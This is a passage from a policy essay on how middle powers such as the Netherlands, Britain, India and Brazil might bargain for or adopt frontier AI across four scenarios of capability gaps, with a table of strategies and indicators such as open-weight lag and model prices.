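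If the model is right, a middle power that trades its chokepoint for access to American AI is making the Vassal's Wager, and would do better to use the chokepoint to slow the race. Leicht also thought that countries poorly placed for an AI-driven economy might try to slow AI progress.

A joint effort could start with trade. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept independent audits and testing before release. The countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on limits to frontier development in time for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

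Such a condition would put the most pressure on developers while they depend on revenue from sales. A developer racing for superintelligence with its government's money could do without its customers in Brazil. Middle powers that want to influence the race this way should therefore start before governments are funding it.

### Three countries in the four worlds

The table suggests what three quite different countries might do in each world.

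| World | Netherlands | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Trade its position in lithography for access early, with other suppliers | Get key companies approved as users of restricted models | Contract for access and keep open models ready |
| Tiered Access | Bargain over machine supply for several years | Meet American security standards and join shared projects | Bargain with its market as part of a group |
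| Transform or Die | Help companies automate quickly | Test cheap models and spread the good ones | Retrain outsourcing workers |
| Adopt for Advantage | Adopt widely and switch between suppliers | Adopt widely and sell testing expertise | Adapt open models to local languages |

The Netherlands has a strong chokepoint in ASML, but an embargo would take years to have much effect. That leverage is more useful in Tiered Access than in Chokepoint World, where the gap could become decisive before then. South Korea is better placed if AI progress is fast, since AI companies would feel the loss of its memory chips within months.

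The Dutch government should therefore agree terms with Washington before it needs them. It can reasonably ask for access in return for cooperating with American export controls, because that cooperation, RUSI warns, exposes the Netherlands to Chinese retaliation.

**Britain** has the AI Security Institute but few hardware assets. The US government and the developers would lose useful tests if Britain stopped cooperating, but American evaluators could do much of that work, so the institute gives Britain more information than leverage. If the premium is large, Britain would do best to use the trust it has built through the institute to get its banks and power companies onto the lists of approved users. It would probably have to offer something else too, such as sites for data centres.

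If the premium is small, the institute can help more people at home. It could tell British hospitals which of the many cheap models are safe enough to use.

**India** does best when the premium is small, because it can adapt free models to its many languages and gain from using them. It has many AI users, though they are not a large share of its population.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that India form a small alliance with France and Japan, combining Indian talent, French low-carbon computing and Japanese precision hardware. If Washington restricted access to models or chips, the group could threaten to switch to open-weight models, or to European chips based on the RISC-V architecture. That threat is believable while open models are nearly as good as the best American ones. If American models were much better, Washington would have the most reason to keep them to itself,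 but the threat would be at its weakest because American officials would know that switching would hurt India badly.

Fast progress with a small premium would also hurt India, because its outsourcing clients could run cheap models themselves. India's access to the same models wouldn't bring the contracts back.

Brazil is in a similar position but has a smaller market. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) places both among the countries whose AI strategies don't aim to win on model capabilities.

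### Signs of which world is arriving

The most useful single sign is how soon an open-weight model matches April's Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Based on the recent lag of roughly four to seven months, one should do so between August and November 2026, or by February 2027 based on the older lag of up to ten months. Kimi K3 fell well short in July. If no open-weight model has caught up by spring 2027, the advantage of frontier models in cyber defence is growing.

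Prices give a broader measure. In April, DeepSeek V4 cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7. A company that pays €7 for work the cheaper model could do for €1 must think the better model is worth at least €6 more. If such customers start switching to cheaper models, the premium they will pay for the better one is shrinking, at least for ordinary office work.

New laws could widen or narrow the gap. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can work together against security threats, including distillation. If they got the exemption and succeeded in limiting distillation, imitators would fall further behind. The paper proposes granting it only to laboratories that regularly publish capable open-weight models, a condition that would tend to narrow the gap. China's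 final export rules matter as much, because Chinese developers now supply the models that most people download.

The pace of progress is harder to judge from outside. The Centre for Future Generations distinguishes its fast scenarios from its gradual ones by whether automated research leads to rapid gains or progress gives way to narrower systems. A government could watch whether each new model does whole jobs that the last one couldn't, and whether these advances are coming faster. The strongest evidence will be inside the laboratories, so a country with its own evaluators has a better chance of seeing it early.

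As of early December 2026, the evidence on the size of the premium is mixed. It still seems small for much everyday work, given cheap Chinese models and the narrowing lag. In cyber defence, the world already looks more like Tiered Access, because Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to everyone but reserves Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. A government that has to choose now could promote adoption in its hospitals and offices while it negotiates access for its banks and power companies.
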